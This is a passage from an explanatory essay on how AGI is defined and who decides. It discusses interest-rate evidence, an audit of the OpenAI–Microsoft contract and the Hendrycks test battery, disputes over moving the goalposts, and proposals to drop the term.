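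The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that investors' beliefs about AGI should show up in real (after-inflation) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates, so expected growth near 10% would bring real rates near 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but they remain far below that level. He also cited a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases.

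Interest rates suggest that investors don't expect an economic transformation soon. They could be wrong, and even if they are right, AGI might exist but spread slowly through the economy. Interest rates are therefore better evidence of whether AGI has been reached when it is defined by economic effects than when it is defined by mental abilities.

### Who may decide

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines whether a definition can settle a public dispute. It scores definitions on five criteria and audits who controls them. It tests them on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Google DeepMind's levels, the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet's definition did not. Economic definitions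 could not settle the claim without data on how much labour machines had replaced. One person chose and scored all the definitions, so others would have to repeat the exercise before anyone could rely on the scores.

The audit is useful even without the scores. The table applies the audit's five questions to the contract as it stood from October 2025 and to the test battery.

| Question | OpenAI and Microsoft's contract | Battery of Hendrycks and colleagues |
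|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the definition? | The two companies | 33 researchers |
| Who gains from the verdict? | OpenAI from an early AGI, Microsoft from a late one | No payment depends on the score |
| Who certifies that a system meets it? | An expert panel, after OpenAI declares AGI | Nobody in particular |
| Can outsiders check? | Hardly, since the profit figure came out through a press report | Yes, but two graders can reach different totals |
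| Who can change it? | The two companies, by agreement | The researchers |

A government that wanted to attach rules to AGI would need both a public standard, which only the battery has, and someone to decide whether a system meets it, which only the contract had. It would also need the power to revise the definition, because otherwise the companies it regulates could decide when the rules apply.

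### Moving the goalposts

Both sides accuse each other of changing the definition to suit themselves. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the technology consultancy Forrester, says Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and accuses him of then shifting the debate to ten harder tasks. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who include Marcus, accuse those who say AGI has arrived of lowering the standard.

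Changing a test can be fair. If an exam paper leaks, a school should set a new one, even if that disappoints pupils who did well on the first. The reason for the change has nothing to do with who passed, and everybody has to sit the new paper. If the school instead adds a music exam after one unpopular pupil passes everything else, it is evading the result. A change is more likely to be fair if the reason for it would have been just as good before the result came in, and if people who are plainly intelligent would pass the new test.

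By this standard, ARC Prize's move from puzzles to games was a correction, because models had effectively practised for the puzzles and people could still do the games. Rejecting the Turing test today isn't necessarily an evasion either, since Block published his objection in 1981, decades before any machine passed. Someone who considered the test decisive until GPT-4.5 passed it, and then lost interest, needs a stronger justification for the change.

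Forrester overstates the problem with Marcus's timing. Marcus and Brundage published their ten tasks around the end of 2024, well before both Astra and the battery. Forrester is right that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, since nearly all intelligent people would fail the prize-level ones. Marcus also has a stake in the result, because the tasks are the terms of a bet between him and Brundage.

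People who announce AGI can also change their standards. Huang's post in September did not mention the billion-dollar company he had used as his standard in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) says OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, whereas the charter defines it by economically valuable work. The looser definition is easier to claim to have met, because it doesn't require anyone to count jobs.

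### Whether to drop the term

The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society that the word "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. Some researchers conclude that the term does more harm than good. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and co-authors argue that it creates an illusion of agreement about what the field is trying to build. They want researchers to state specific goals instead, pursue several different ones, and include more people in choosing them.

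Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar conclusion for a different reason in their 2025 essay "AGI is not a milestone". They argue that the economy will not suddenly transform when AI reaches a particular level of ability, because businesses take a long time to change how they work. If they are right, knowing the date on which AGI arrives would do little to help employers and governments decide what to do next.

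Contracts and laws can draw a line without defining AGI, although the need for a line is the usual argument for a definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes this argument for any rule or payment that depends on AGI, since nobody can apply such a rule until someone fixes what the word means. OpenAI and Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and good reason to find a workable definition. They tried a profit figure and an expert panel, then replaced both with dates. Governments can't regulate dangerous abilities by date, but they can name the abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help. Testing for one of those is hard, but it doesn't require agreement on what general intelligence is.
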